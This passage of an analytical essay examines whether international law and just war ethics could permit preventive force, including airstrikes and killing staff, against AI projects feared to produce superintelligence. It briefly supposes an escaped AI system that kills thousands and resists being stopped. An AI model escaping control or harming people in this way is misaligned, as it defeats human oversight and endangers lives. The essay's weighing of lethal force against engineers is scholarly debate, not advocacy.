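The main test came in Syria. In June 2014 the armed group Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and in September Iraq asked for help. Three days later the United States told the Security Council that it was attacking the group in Syria to defend Iraq and itself, because the Syrian government "cannot and will not" confront the group. Canada, Australia and Turkey used the same argument in their own letters the following year. Germany and Belgium relied instead on Syria's loss of effective control over the area Islamic State had seized, a narrower ground because outsiders can see who controls a town.

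Syria protested that nobody had asked for its consent, and Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador objected too. So did Russia, although it had made a similar argument in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia. In November 2015 the Council urged states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in compliance with international law, but it didn't say what the law allowed. In 2016 the scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks found that about ten states had explicitly endorsed the doctrine and four had objected, while most had taken no clear position. Several governments criticized the doctrine at an informal meeting that Mexico convened in 2021, and it remains contested.

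An escaped AI system (Case C) would be a hard test for the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Terranova describes a similar problem with armed groups that use AI weapons. AI may strengthen attackers faster than poor countries can pay for defenses. Those countries would then count as "unable", and the doctrine would let stronger states bomb them because they couldn't afford to defend themselves. Some scholars also judge a government's ability partly by its reputation for obeying international law, which would make it easy to declare an unpopular government "unable" when that is convenient. Terranova would drop "unable" and permit force only if the host state is unwilling to act.

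That would protect a government that is trying but failing to remove an escaped system. It would also let that government refuse foreign strikes while the system killed people elsewhere, which the victims' governments would be unlikely to accept. The German and Belgian approach doesn't solve the problem either, because a system hidden in a commercial data center might leave the government in control of everything except the computers.

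### The doctrine of pre-emption

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The administration argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction and the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This is the official doctrine closest to the case for bombing a data center before it produces a superintelligence, because in both the size of the danger makes up for missing evidence about when and how the attack will come.

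Most governments rejected the doctrine. In 2004 the High-level Panel that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had set up after the invasion of Iraq accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but advised states to take preventive cases to the Security Council. It reasoned that in a world full of perceived threats, unilateral preventive force was too great a risk, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It also advised against rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51. At the 2005 World Summit, governments declared only that the Charter was sufficient for the full range of threats, and did not endorse even the panel's view of imminence.

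The United States defended the Iraq war in a letter telling the Security Council that Iraq had breached the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, although the war is often remembered as the doctrine in action. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), by a lawyer who helped draft such letters for the US government, concludes that the United States has never adopted preventive self-defense as a legal position. That fairly describes its formal claims, though the 2002 strategy came very close. Even if other states had accepted the invasion, they would mostly have been accepting a reading of old Council resolutions. Most speakers in the Council's debate a week after the invasion opposed the war, and Annan later called it illegal. The failure to find the weapons probably hurt the idea of preventive war more than the legal arguments did.

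### What made the 2001 change last

The United States was as powerful in 2003 as in 2001, so power alone can't explain why governments accepted its first claim and rejected its second. In 2001 the attack had already happened and nobody disputed it. Sympathy was wide because the dead came from dozens of countries and many governments feared similar attacks at home. The Security Council referred to the right of self-defense before the United States used force. The enemy was an organization with a known leader who had publicly declared war on Americans, and only three states had recognized the government that sheltered it.

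In 2003, Iraq had not attacked the United States, and the Security Council was split. The Syrian case falls in between. Islamic State had attacked Iraq, Iraq had asked for help, and almost nobody defended the group, but Syria was a UN member allied with a permanent member of the Council. Governments' reactions followed roughly the same order. The three episodes form a consistent pattern, but they can't prove a general law of legal change.

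Watkin thinks international lawyers should be ready to adapt again. He argues that some of the limits on self-defense reflect the Cold War, when lawyers worried mainly about the opening attack in a war between the two blocs. He would judge a series of attacks as a whole and treat a ceasefire as a pause in one continuing conflict. His argument has some merit, but it gives opponents of superintelligence little support because it depends on a long record of attacks, which a company training a model does not have.

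### Applying the precedent to AI

A state that bombed an AI project today would have a weaker legal case than the United States had for invading Iraq in 2003. It could not cite an attack, or even old Security Council resolutions that the target had broken. Accounts of the Council's September 2026 meeting mention no government calling even the intrusion at Hugging Face an armed attack.

A limited disaster could change this quickly. Suppose an escaped AI system shut down hospitals and power grids in several countries, and 20,000 people died before engineers contained it. The harm would be undeniable and sympathy widespread. The Security Council would almost certainly meet within a day and might adopt something like Resolution 1368. If the system had planned the harm and resisted attempts to stop it, governments might well call it an attack. If it had simply malfunctioned, they would more likely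 treat the disaster as an accident, like Chernobyl.

Even the first reaction would not clearly help an advocate of preventive strikes, because states would be accepting force against the system that had killed people and its surviving copies. Bombing a different company that was training a different model would go further, much like the move from al-Qaeda to Iraq that most governments refused to make.

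Alternatively, the rule could expand. In its October 2001 letter to the Security Council, the United States said it might need to act against other organizations and other states, and over the next fifteen years it attacked armed groups in Yemen, Somalia, Pakistan, Libya and Syria, some of which didn't exist in 2001. A right to destroy one lethal system might expand in the same way to cover models built by similar methods, especially if the developer refused inspection, and how far it expanded would depend on how frightened other governments were.

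Resolution 1373 may be a better guide to what would happen first after an AI disaster. The Security Council adopted it only 17 days after the attacks, and it could act just as fast to pass a resolution on AI modeled on the one about weapons proliferation. But if Yudkowsky is right to expect no survivable disaster that would warn governments in time, neither such a resolution nor a looser right of self-defense would help.

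Self-defense law is least likely to change if the great powers are the ones developing superintelligence. States have mostly used the wider right of self-defense against weak countries. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, is an exception, but the US raid on bin Laden there lasted less than an hour and did not target Pakistani forces. India went further in 2019, when it bombed what it called a terrorist camp in Pakistan and described the strike as "non-military pre-emptive action". Pakistan bombed Indian territory the next day.

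In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty rule can pass quickly into custom only if state practice includes that of the states "whose interests are specially affected". For a rule allowing states to bomb AI projects, those would be the United States and China above all. They would have to accept that others may attack their AI industries. If they claimed the right only against everyone else, they would be claiming a privilege, which custom can't confer without the consent of the states exposed to it.

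### Whether calling a threat existential wins legal acceptance

An advocate might answer that governments would relax the usual conditions if they believed a country's existence was at stake. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the best recent evidence on this, because Israel called Iran an existential threat both times.

*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) forwarded to the UN a letter from Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar called Iran's nuclear and missile programs an "existential and imminent threat" and said that Israel had used its last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. But he also relied on the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024, on attacks by groups that Iran armed, and on an "ongoing armed conflict". Ten days later, in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the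 Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the United States claimed collective self-defense of Israel and cited an "existential threat posed to United States interests in the region", a phrase that has little to do with the survival of a state.

On February 28, 2026, the two countries began a much larger war. Danon told reporters that day that they had acted "to stop an existential threat", according to the UN's transcript, *Security Council Media Stakeout* (2026). The American letter to the Council, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), doesn't contain the word "existential". The US ambassador relied instead on an armed conflict that he said was ongoing, and on Iranian hostility since 1979. Neither letter to the Council from Washington, nor Israel's in 2025, rested on the idea that a threat to a state's existence is enough to create a right to use force. By the reasoning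 of the 1986 judgment, the two governments can hardly have established such a right.

Other states didn't supply the missing doctrine. When the Security Council met on June 13, 2025, Sierra Leone's representative regretted a return to the days when a state could use force unilaterally, and Kuwait, speaking for the Gulf monarchies, condemned the strikes whatever their justification. Greece said that Israel had a right to defend itself but that lasting security required diplomacy, according to the United Nations' *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*. A few days later, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to self-defense, as Outlook India reported. That was the closest any group came to accepting the strikes, but the dispute was over whether they were an exercise of that right, not whether Israel had it.

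After the United States joined Israel's strikes on Iran on June 22, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes in the UN Security Council, according to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025). Six governments besides Iran doubted or denied that the strikes were legal. In a letter circulated by the Council (UN Security Council, 2025), Iran said that pre-emptive self-defense had no standing in law and cited the resolution that condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

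The political reaction to the 2026 strikes on Iran was milder than the legal one. Canada and Australia supported the United States within hours, in statements quoted in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Canada's prime minister later called the operation "inconsistent with international law". Belgium's foreign minister said it did not comply with the rules but was justified for global security. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought classifying it under international law would have "relatively little effect". Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it. In the Security Council, Colombia's representative warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defense, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*.

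The Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817* (2026), which dealt with Iran's missile and drone attacks on its neighbors. It passed by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, and did not mention the attack on Iran. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, is surely right to attribute this omission to the American veto and not to read it as a finding that the war was lawful.

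Scholars disagree about what the mild reactions mean. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggest that governments may be reviving the old right of self-preservation that the Charter replaced, though they consider such a revival highly problematic. Dannenbaum and Hamilton reply that neither attacker defined a doctrine it would let others use, and that allies kept quiet because they feared Washington or welcomed the likely result.

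Dannenbaum and Hamilton have the better evidence on the legal question, but Shany and Cohen are right that several governments cared less about the law than about stopping Iran. An advocate of strikes on AI projects could expect the same tolerance only in similar conditions. Those conditions were unusually favorable because a superpower was attacking an isolated government that had killed thousands of protesters the month before. One difference helps the AI case: most governments judging Israel's claim were not in danger themselves, whereas a government that believed the extinction argument would be judging a threat to its own people.

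### Regulating preparation for war

The law could change without giving states more permission to use force. International law has rules for starting and fighting wars, but very few for preparing for them. Lubin's 2025 article, *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, proposes to fill that gap with a law of just preparation for war. His main concern is that engineers make decisions that determine what soldiers do in battle years later. They build legal interpretations and value judgments into military software, and if a machine later contributes to an unlawful attack, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible.

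Lubin sorts preparation into four kinds: developing and trading arms, placing forces or capabilities in advance (including malware hidden in a rival's networks), gathering intelligence, and training soldiers. He thinks military AI could justify a treaty of its own. More often, he expects lawyers to bring the idea into existing human rights and humanitarian law, reading old rules in light of new technology while staying within their text and purpose. A small model for this already exists in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops a new weapon to check whether using it would be unlawful.

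The proposal would appeal to anyone worried about superintelligence because it would apply during development, when a project can still be stopped. It would impose duties on the state building the system without giving anyone else a right to attack. It best fits Case A, where a government builds a system to dominate its rivals. It fits Case B less well, because the reckless company isn't preparing for war unless the army is its customer. Lubin writes about violations of the laws of war and doesn't discuss extinction, so the duties he proposes might make states document a military superintelligence better without preventing anyone from building it.

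Governments would also have to agree to duties of just preparation. States have guarded their freedom to arm themselves, and the idea has critics even among ethicists. Roger Wertheimer, whom Lubin quotes, complains that writers on just preparation tend to start with policies they already favor and use the prestige of just war theory to promote them. The same could happen with AI. But if governments did accept such duties, other states could respond to a breach with protests, lawsuits and non-forcible countermeasures, which are easier to reverse than an airstrike.

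### A looser rule would be open to everyone

Loosening the law of self-defense would also help states that want to use force for other purposes. In *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (Center for International Policy, 2026), Khachatryan objects that the case for attacking Iran over weapons it might build later "has no limiting principle". It would apply to any state that a powerful neighbor expects to become dangerous. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, for example, he invoked Article 51 and said that the West's conduct threatened the very existence of the Russian state.

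The best reply is that AI could be a narrow exception. Unlike an ordinary weapon, superintelligence might kill the attacker's people as well as the target's, and only a few projects in the world could produce it. States could accept force against those projects only. A would-be conqueror could not use that rule to justify invading a neighbor without large data centers.

The exception for armed groups was also meant to be narrow. It began with an organization that had just killed thousands of people, but in January 2018 Turkey cited Resolution 1373, among other resolutions, when it sent troops into northern Syria to fight Kurdish forces. An AI exception would have a vaguer trigger, because investigators can establish that a group carried out a bombing, but nobody can yet establish that a training run will produce a superintelligence. A limit on computing power, like the one in MIRI's draft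 treaty, would be easier to check but would also cover ordinary models.

Advocates could narrow the exception by adding the safeguards that a Kosovo-style defense would need, such as independent evidence and a refused inspection. These conditions are sensible, but customary law is a poor way to create them. It develops from what governments do and how others react, so it tends to produce general principles. Custom did settle on an exact twelve-mile limit for territorial waters, but only after governments had spent years negotiating the figure. If states could agree on a computing threshold, an inspection procedure and a body to judge the evidence, they would already have most of a treaty. If the United States and China were among those states, very few projects would remain outside the agreement as possible targets.

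## Moral arguments: preventive war and supreme emergency

Someone who accepts that the law forbids a strike on an AI project can still think the strike would be right. The main moral questions are then whether a government may use force against people who have not yet done any harm, and whether a danger can be so extreme that a government may deliberately kill civilians, which just war ethics otherwise forbids. Most of the relevant philosophy is about the Second World War or dates from the years around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and few philosophers seem to have applied it to extinction by AI. Recent papers on superintelligence mostly treat preventive war as a danger to avoid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, looks for ways the United States could assure rivals that it wouldn't use an AI advantage to trample them, so that they have less reason to attack first.

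### Force against a harm not yet done

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that preventive war can be just but very rarely is. He points out that all defense is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that more harm is coming. That evidence is imperfect, since an attacker may be incompetent or change his mind, and a more distant threat can sometimes be more certain.

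In McMahan's Paralysis Case, an illness will leave you unable to move in about a week, and an old enemy has told you that he will kill you then. You have read his plans in his diary, but the police think you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill the man first if nothing else would save you. People who expect a superintelligence to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it think humanity is in a similar position. But the enemy in the example has announced what he will do and has started preparing. A company training a model has no such plan, and the machine that might kill everyone doesn't exist yet.

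The moral case for preventive war depends heavily on what the attacker can know. Randall Dipert, a philosopher writing after the invasion of Iraq, also thought that some preventive wars could be moral, but that these rare cases depend on questions of knowledge. McMahan suggests counting how many of the predictions about governments in last month's newspapers came true, but no such record exists for predictions of what a superintelligence will do.

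In *Preventive War* (2004; partial Russian translation 2016), David Luban asks which rule would work best if every government followed it. He concludes that governments should keep the ban on striking first because it prevents wars, and he thinks preventing wars matters more than protecting sovereignty. If governments could fight to forestall distant threats, wars would become too frequent and too routine. Any rival's military build-up would be a reason to attack, and the rival, expecting this, would have a reason to attack first.

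Luban allows an exception for serious threats from rogue states, by which he means militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. In a reply, Henry Shue (2005) described Luban's article as largely a defense of the Bush administration's policy and asked whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous.

An aggressive dictatorship building a superintelligence to dominate its rivals (Case A) could fall under the exception. A reckless company whose government tolerates its work (Case B) probably could not. Luban excludes threats whose gravity doesn't depend on the target's intentional acts, because otherwise his doctrine would justify too many wars. One could argue about the wording, since the company trains its model on purpose, but a disaster in Case B would be an accident, and Luban's limit seems to exclude accidents.

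Supporters of strikes can answer both Luban and the lawyers that an exception for AI would be narrow. Someone who judges rules by their results and thinks extinction is likely should accept a rule that leads to a few more wars if it prevents extinction. But it would have to be a rule that real governments could apply, including ones that lie or make mistakes, and the wars might be between nuclear powers.

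Michael Walzer rejects preventive war but is more lenient about lesser force. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, which shaped the modern debate, Walzer (1977) wrote that nobody may attack soldiers for hostility that is still "prospective and imaginary". In a preface to the 2006 edition, he added that governments may use "force short of war" against a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous in the past. His example was the containment of Iraq after 1991 through an embargo, inspections and no-fly zones, which foreign aircraft enforced by bombing radar.

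On this view, a single airstrike on a data center might count as force short of war. But Walzer is lenient about such measures because they lack war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences", and a strike on a nuclear power might have such consequences. A chip embargo or compulsory inspections would be easier to defend. He also blames the failure of containment partly on the countries that opposed the 2003 war but had left the United States to do almost all the work of containing Iraq. The same criticism seems to apply to governments that would oppose strikes on AI projects but do nothing else to restrain those projects.

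### Whether the people in the building are liable

Philosophers call people liable to attack if their own actions mean that attacking them would not wrong them. In traditional just war theory, people become liable by actively threatening others, as soldiers do, so a preventive war has no proper targets. McMahan instead thinks people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, which can happen before any attack.

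McMahan contrasts this with the case of a five-year-old boy whose genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer. He thinks it might be permissible to lock the boy up for life. But this would wrong the boy, who has done nothing, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide. Destroying an empty data center would resemble this kind of quarantine. It would kill nobody, but the attackers would owe the owners compensation.

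A person or a country can also become liable before attacking by committing a lesser wrong that makes a later attack more likely. One of McMahan's examples is a violent husband who holds his wife captive for two days and will probably kill her. Captivity that short wouldn't justify killing him, but together with the danger to her life it might. The wrong has to contribute to the danger, so cheating on his taxes wouldn't make him liable. People can also become liable by taking the first steps in a plan to attack or, more controversially, just by firmly intending to attack.

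A secret training run by a country that had promised not to conduct one would resemble the husband's offense. An AI treaty might strengthen the moral case for force against a cheating member even if it couldn't make force lawful. The leaders of a state in Case A could be liable for planning an attack. In Case B nobody is planning an attack, but McMahan's general test doesn't require malice. Executives who knowingly take a serious risk of killing everyone are responsible for an unjust threat.

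Most of the people in the building would have had little say in that decision. Scher and colleagues want the threat of airstrikes to deter even people who wrongly think that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial, which would include many engineers. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) counts people who mistakenly, but with good reason, believe that a risky activity is safe among "minimally responsible threateners". In a 2014 article he proposed that such a person is liable to no more than the harm she risks causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility. Any further harm to her would need a separate justification as the lesser evil.

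Bazargan wasn't writing about extinction, and his formula gives strange results when so many lives are at stake. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, which is 80 million deaths on average, and a thousand engineers contribute equally to the risk. Each engineer's share is 80,000 deaths. Even if an honest mistake reduces her responsibility to a thousandth, the result is 80 deaths, so she would be liable to lethal force. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the result is 0.008 deaths and she would not be liable. But if the chance is 50%, the result for an electrician who contributed a millionth of the risk, with the same discount for honest error, is 4 deaths. Few people would accept that wiring a cooling system makes someone a legitimate target. The formula is probably unreliable with numbers this large, which is a problem for anyone who wants to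 use it to justify killing the staff.

An engineer who puts the risk at 10% and keeps working has a much weaker excuse than one who has good reason to think the project safe. She might say that if she quit, someone else would take her job and the danger would be the same, but few philosophers would fully excuse a soldier in an unjust army on those grounds.

Guards contribute very little to the danger. McMahan thinks that conscripts who don't know their government is planning an unjust war bear very little responsibility for it, and that a preventive attack on them must therefore meet a very strict standard of proportionality. A guard at a commercial data center is in a similar position. Cleaners, and technicians who look after other customers' machines, have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

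Walzer judges whether civilians may be attacked in wartime by what they make. An army may attack workers in a tank factory, but only while they are in the factory, and it may not attack workers who process the army's food. By this test, engineers building an AI weapon in Case A would be like munitions workers if their country was already at war. The test does not support attacking the engineers in Case B, where there is no war and no army to supply. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reported that software engineers and data centers both became targets in the 2026 war with Iran, so the distinction already matters in practice.

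Killing engineers at home is even harder to justify. In *War as Self-Defense*, McMahan (2004) argues that a threat in war can unfold in phases, so soldiers may attack enemies who are asleep. In his analogy, a gang has invaded a house and plans to kill the family the next day, and the family may kill the gang members in their sleep. But the gang has already invaded, whereas engineers who have gone home for the night have not attacked anyone.

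If nobody can wrong people who never come to exist, risking the loss of future generations might seem to make no one liable. Bowen and Goodrich (2025) argue in *In defense of no one* that liability requires only that a person would be acting impermissibly, all things considered, not that they threaten to wrong someone. If they are right, the loss of future generations could count toward the liability of those who risk it, but it wouldn't make the cleaners liable, since they aren't doing anything impermissible.

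### Making the attacker answer for it

A different approach would let governments use preventive force only under institutions that hold them accountable. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes such a scheme, based on the idea that everyone's basic human rights count, whatever their country. A government that wanted to use preventive force would present its evidence to other states and agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate afterward. It would face penalties if its claims proved false. Governments that opposed the action would also have to answer for doing so. If the Security Council refused permission, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

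After a strike on a data center, investigators could find out how many chips the building held, whether the attackers had described their intelligence honestly, and whether they could have waited until the staff had left. Families of the dead could claim compensation from a fund that the attackers had paid into beforehand. This would partly meet what McMahan thinks a government owes innocent people it harms for the sake of others.

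But investigators still could not determine what the unfinished system would have done, which is the question that matters most. The penalties might deter a government that was using AI as a pretext, but a fine would hardly deter one that sincerely expected extinction. And if the opponents of a strike were wrong and everyone died, no one could hold them accountable.

A coalition of democracies is also the wrong body for this problem because it would exclude China. A vote by American allies to bomb a Chinese project would look like one side in a race attacking the other. Still, a coalition could adopt the scheme's two useful features, public evidence and consent to a later investigation, without the rest.

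### The vulnerable world argument

Nick Bostrom made a broader case for preventive enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it and that cannot be un-invented. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from materials as common as glass and metal. He argues that some people would have used such bombs, and that ordinary policing could not have stopped them from destroying cities.

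Bostrom thinks the world is exposed to this danger because it is in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably stop states, and people have a wide range of motives. A civilization that drew a black ball might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance or both. Several companies racing to build something that could kill everyone, with governments that won't restrain them, fit his description fairly well.

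The 2019 paper is mostly about surveillance and governance. Bostrom addressed force more directly in a 2002 article on existential risks, where he wrote that a powerful country or coalition might have to act alone and preemptively, even if this infringed another country's sovereignty. The argument supports people like Yudkowsky on one important point, that rules enforced by punishing violators afterward are useless if a single violation kills everyone.

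Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't show that superintelligence is a "black ball," a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Experts disagree about whether it is. The hypothesis also supports a global authority much better than it supports a strike by one state, since unilateral strikes result from the anarchy that Bostrom wants to reduce. But an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project might become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom acknowledges this, and presents his hypothesis as one reason for stronger controls that other reasons might outweigh.

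The philosopher Émile Torres has criticized Bostrom more sharply. In a 2021 essay, Torres warned that people who believe humanity's whole future is at stake can come to regard almost any present harm as acceptable. This criticism concerns how people might use the argument and doesn't refute the hypothesis. But it is a good reason to limit what a government may do to prevent extinction, and the limit usually proposed is the ban on deliberately killing civilians.

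### Britain in 1940 and the guilt that remains

Walzer thinks that even the ban on killing civilians can give way in a supreme emergency, a phrase that comes from Winston Churchill. For Walzer, the danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". An army that is about to lose an ordinary war therefore may not kill civilians, and neither may a government that faces a horrifying but still distant danger.

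Walzer's main example is Britain after the fall of France in the summer of 1940. Nazi Germany was winning everywhere, and he calls Nazism "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives". Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which were extremely inaccurate. A 1941 study found that about a third of the crews failed to attack their target, and only a third of the rest dropped their bombs within five miles of it. From late 1940 the air force aimed at city centers. By 1942 its main targets were working-class neighborhoods.

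Walzer describes Britain's decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi victory. He thinks British leaders could justify it while a German victory seemed close and they had no other way to prevent it. By the summer of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany, and the emergency had passed. The bombing continued for almost three more years. It killed some 300,000 Germans in all, most of them after the justification had ended.

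On this account, the bombing wronged the people it killed even during the emergency. They had done nothing to lose their rights, which the government overrode but did not cancel. Walzer calls leaders who give such orders "murderers, though in a good cause". He doesn't want courts to punish them, but he thinks they must accept responsibility openly. He sees a partial acknowledgment of the wrong in Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, who received no peerage after the war although other well-known commanders did. Walzer thinks it would have been better if Churchill had told the country about the wrong done to secure its survival.

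Some readers find this incoherent, because it seems to say that the same act is both right and wrong. The philosopher Brian Orend calls supreme emergency a moral tragedy, in which a government does wrong whatever it chooses. Bellamy discusses this reading in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*. Walzer's insistence on guilt has a practical purpose, because leaders who must admit to a crime have a reason to stop as soon as they can. Without that admission they may continue, as Britain did after 1942.

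### Who may claim the exemption

The philosopher Tony Coady objects that the supreme emergency exemption favors states. As Lowy explains in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, Walzer's supreme emergency involves imminent danger to an established political community such as a state. In *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, Coady (2004) asks in effect why a state may bomb civilians to survive if a stateless people or a rebel movement may not. He condemns terrorism without exceptions for anyone.

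The problem has arisen in practice. The cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi defended Palestinian suicide bombings as the only means available. A Crooked Timber blog post, *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, asked whether someone who accepts Walzer's exemption could consistently condemn him if he were right about the facts. Schwenkenbecher (2009) argues in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* that the exemption, as Walzer describes it, also justifies terrorism against innocent people. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether an enemy could invoke the idea too.

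In 2006, the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman raised a different problem. If the exemption rested on choosing the lesser evil, the number of deaths on each side should matter, but most people would let a small nation facing massacre kill a larger number of innocent enemy civilians to survive. Statman suggested that self-defense might explain the permission better. But self-defense normally allows force only against people who have some part in the threat, which excludes children in a bombed city.

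*Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund 2011) defends Walzer's exemption, arguing that it has tight limits and fits the value he places on political communities. That may be right, but the limits depend on people applying them honestly when they are terrified and least likely to do so.

The threat of human extinction would remove some of these objections. Because everyone would be in danger, the supreme emergency argument would not favor states over stateless peoples, and the lesser-evil calculation would no longer weigh one nation's lives against another's. The civilians a strike killed would have been among the people it was meant to save. If the strike lowered their risk of death, they might have had reason to accept it in advance, whereas no German civilian had such a reason to accept British bombing in 1942.

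However, the worry that anyone can claim the exemption becomes much worse. Walzer has in mind political leaders who act for a community that has put them in office, but nobody holds office on behalf of humanity. Anyone who believes the extinction argument, whether a government official or a lone attacker with a firebomb, could claim to be acting for everyone. Limiting the exemption to governments would bring back the favoritism that Coady objects to, and it would still leave the decision to whichever government was most frightened.

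### Whether extinction by AI is a supreme emergency

Extinction meets Walzer's condition about the kind of danger better than anything he discussed. He was inclined to think, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to exterminate or enslave a single nation could be enough, because a world where whole peoples suffer this is "literally unbearable". Extinction would destroy every nation. A careless company could cause it by accident, without anything as evil as Nazism, but it would be strange to require evil intent before counting the death of everyone as horrifying enough. The fear of domination in Case A is closer to what Walzer described, though a rival's lead in AI is far from a Nazi conquest.

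Closeness is a much greater problem. In the summer of 1940 the German army was across the Channel from England, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence is months or decades away. Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off German iron ore. The British laid the mines on April 8, 1940. Germany invaded the next day, and Norway lost its independence while the ore kept flowing. Walzer condemned the mining because the British had overridden neutral rights "at the first minute rather than the last". A coalition that bombed a data center under construction in a country that threatened nobody would be open to the same criticism.

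Walzer doesn't require certainty. He gives no figure for the chance of a German victory, saying only that the more certain it seemed, the easier it was to justify the bombing. But he expects leaders to have studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives, and their fear must not be "hysterical or self-serving". On AI, the best advice is divided. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers who lack concrete evidence will probably dismiss the danger as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. Dismissing it could be a disastrous mistake, but when the estimated risk is near 1%, it is hard to call the country's position desperate.

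The atomic bomb shows that the fear behind an emergency measure can turn out to be mistaken. Refugee scientists urged the United States to build the bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would get there first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. Albert Einstein said later that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known. But by late 1944 the scientists no longer controlled the project, and the United States went on to use the bomb on Japan, which Walzer thinks had never posed a threat like the Nazi one. Measures adopted against a feared superintelligence could likewise outlast the fear or be used against other targets.

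The permanence of the danger, already a problem for anticipatory self-defense, also makes it a poor fit for the supreme emergency exemption, which is meant to be temporary. Britain's emergency lasted about two years. Walzer faced a similar problem with nuclear deterrence, which involves a standing threat to kill civilians. He reluctantly accepted deterrence, concluding that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition. Extending the exemption to superintelligence would create a second permanent emergency, which few people would want.

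### When a strike would need the exemption

A conventional airstrike on a data center may not need the supreme emergency exemption, because that exemption applies only to deliberate attacks on civilians. Under the older principle of double effect, soldiers may carry out a legitimate act that they know will kill civilians, provided the deaths are neither their goal nor their means and the good they achieve is large enough to compensate. The attackers of a data center want to destroy chips, and the strike would succeed just as well if the building were empty.

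Walzer thinks this principle is too easy to satisfy, so he adds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths even at some risk to themselves. In 1943 the Allies wanted to destroy a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's atomic research. They sent commandos instead of bombers to spare Norwegian civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American bombers attacked the plant and killed 22 civilians.

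A coalition trying to limit deaths would consider cutting the power or sending in a sabotage team before it sent aircraft. If it had to bomb, it could strike when few people were at work, though even careful timing may not be enough. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, although McMahan says that nobody died and praises Israel for attacking on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. The attackers could also warn the staff to leave. An hour's warning wouldn't let the owners move thousands of chips, but it might let them copy the model's weights to another site. A coalition that feared an almost finished model would therefore be tempted to give no warning. Walzer would require soldiers to accept considerable risk, but not to take a precaution that was almost certain to make the attack fail.

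Double effect applies only if the strike is a legitimate act in the first place, so it can't answer the objections to preventive war. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) is stricter about civilians killed as a side effect of war. It argues that only a supreme emergency can justify a war, if such emergencies exist at all. If that is right, even a carefully timed strike would have to meet Walzer's two conditions if it was likely to kill bystanders. Before a superintelligence existed, the strike would probably fail the condition that the danger be close.

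Other ways of stopping AI would need the exemption even on the more lenient view. If a government killed researchers because their knowledge would let a company rebuild, the researchers' deaths would be the purpose of the attack. Some researchers might be liable to attack, but family members killed with them at home would not be. Bombing or starving a city until its government closed an AI program would be terror in the sense Walzer applied to British bombing. So would a nuclear threat against a country's population, at least if the coalition meant to carry it out.

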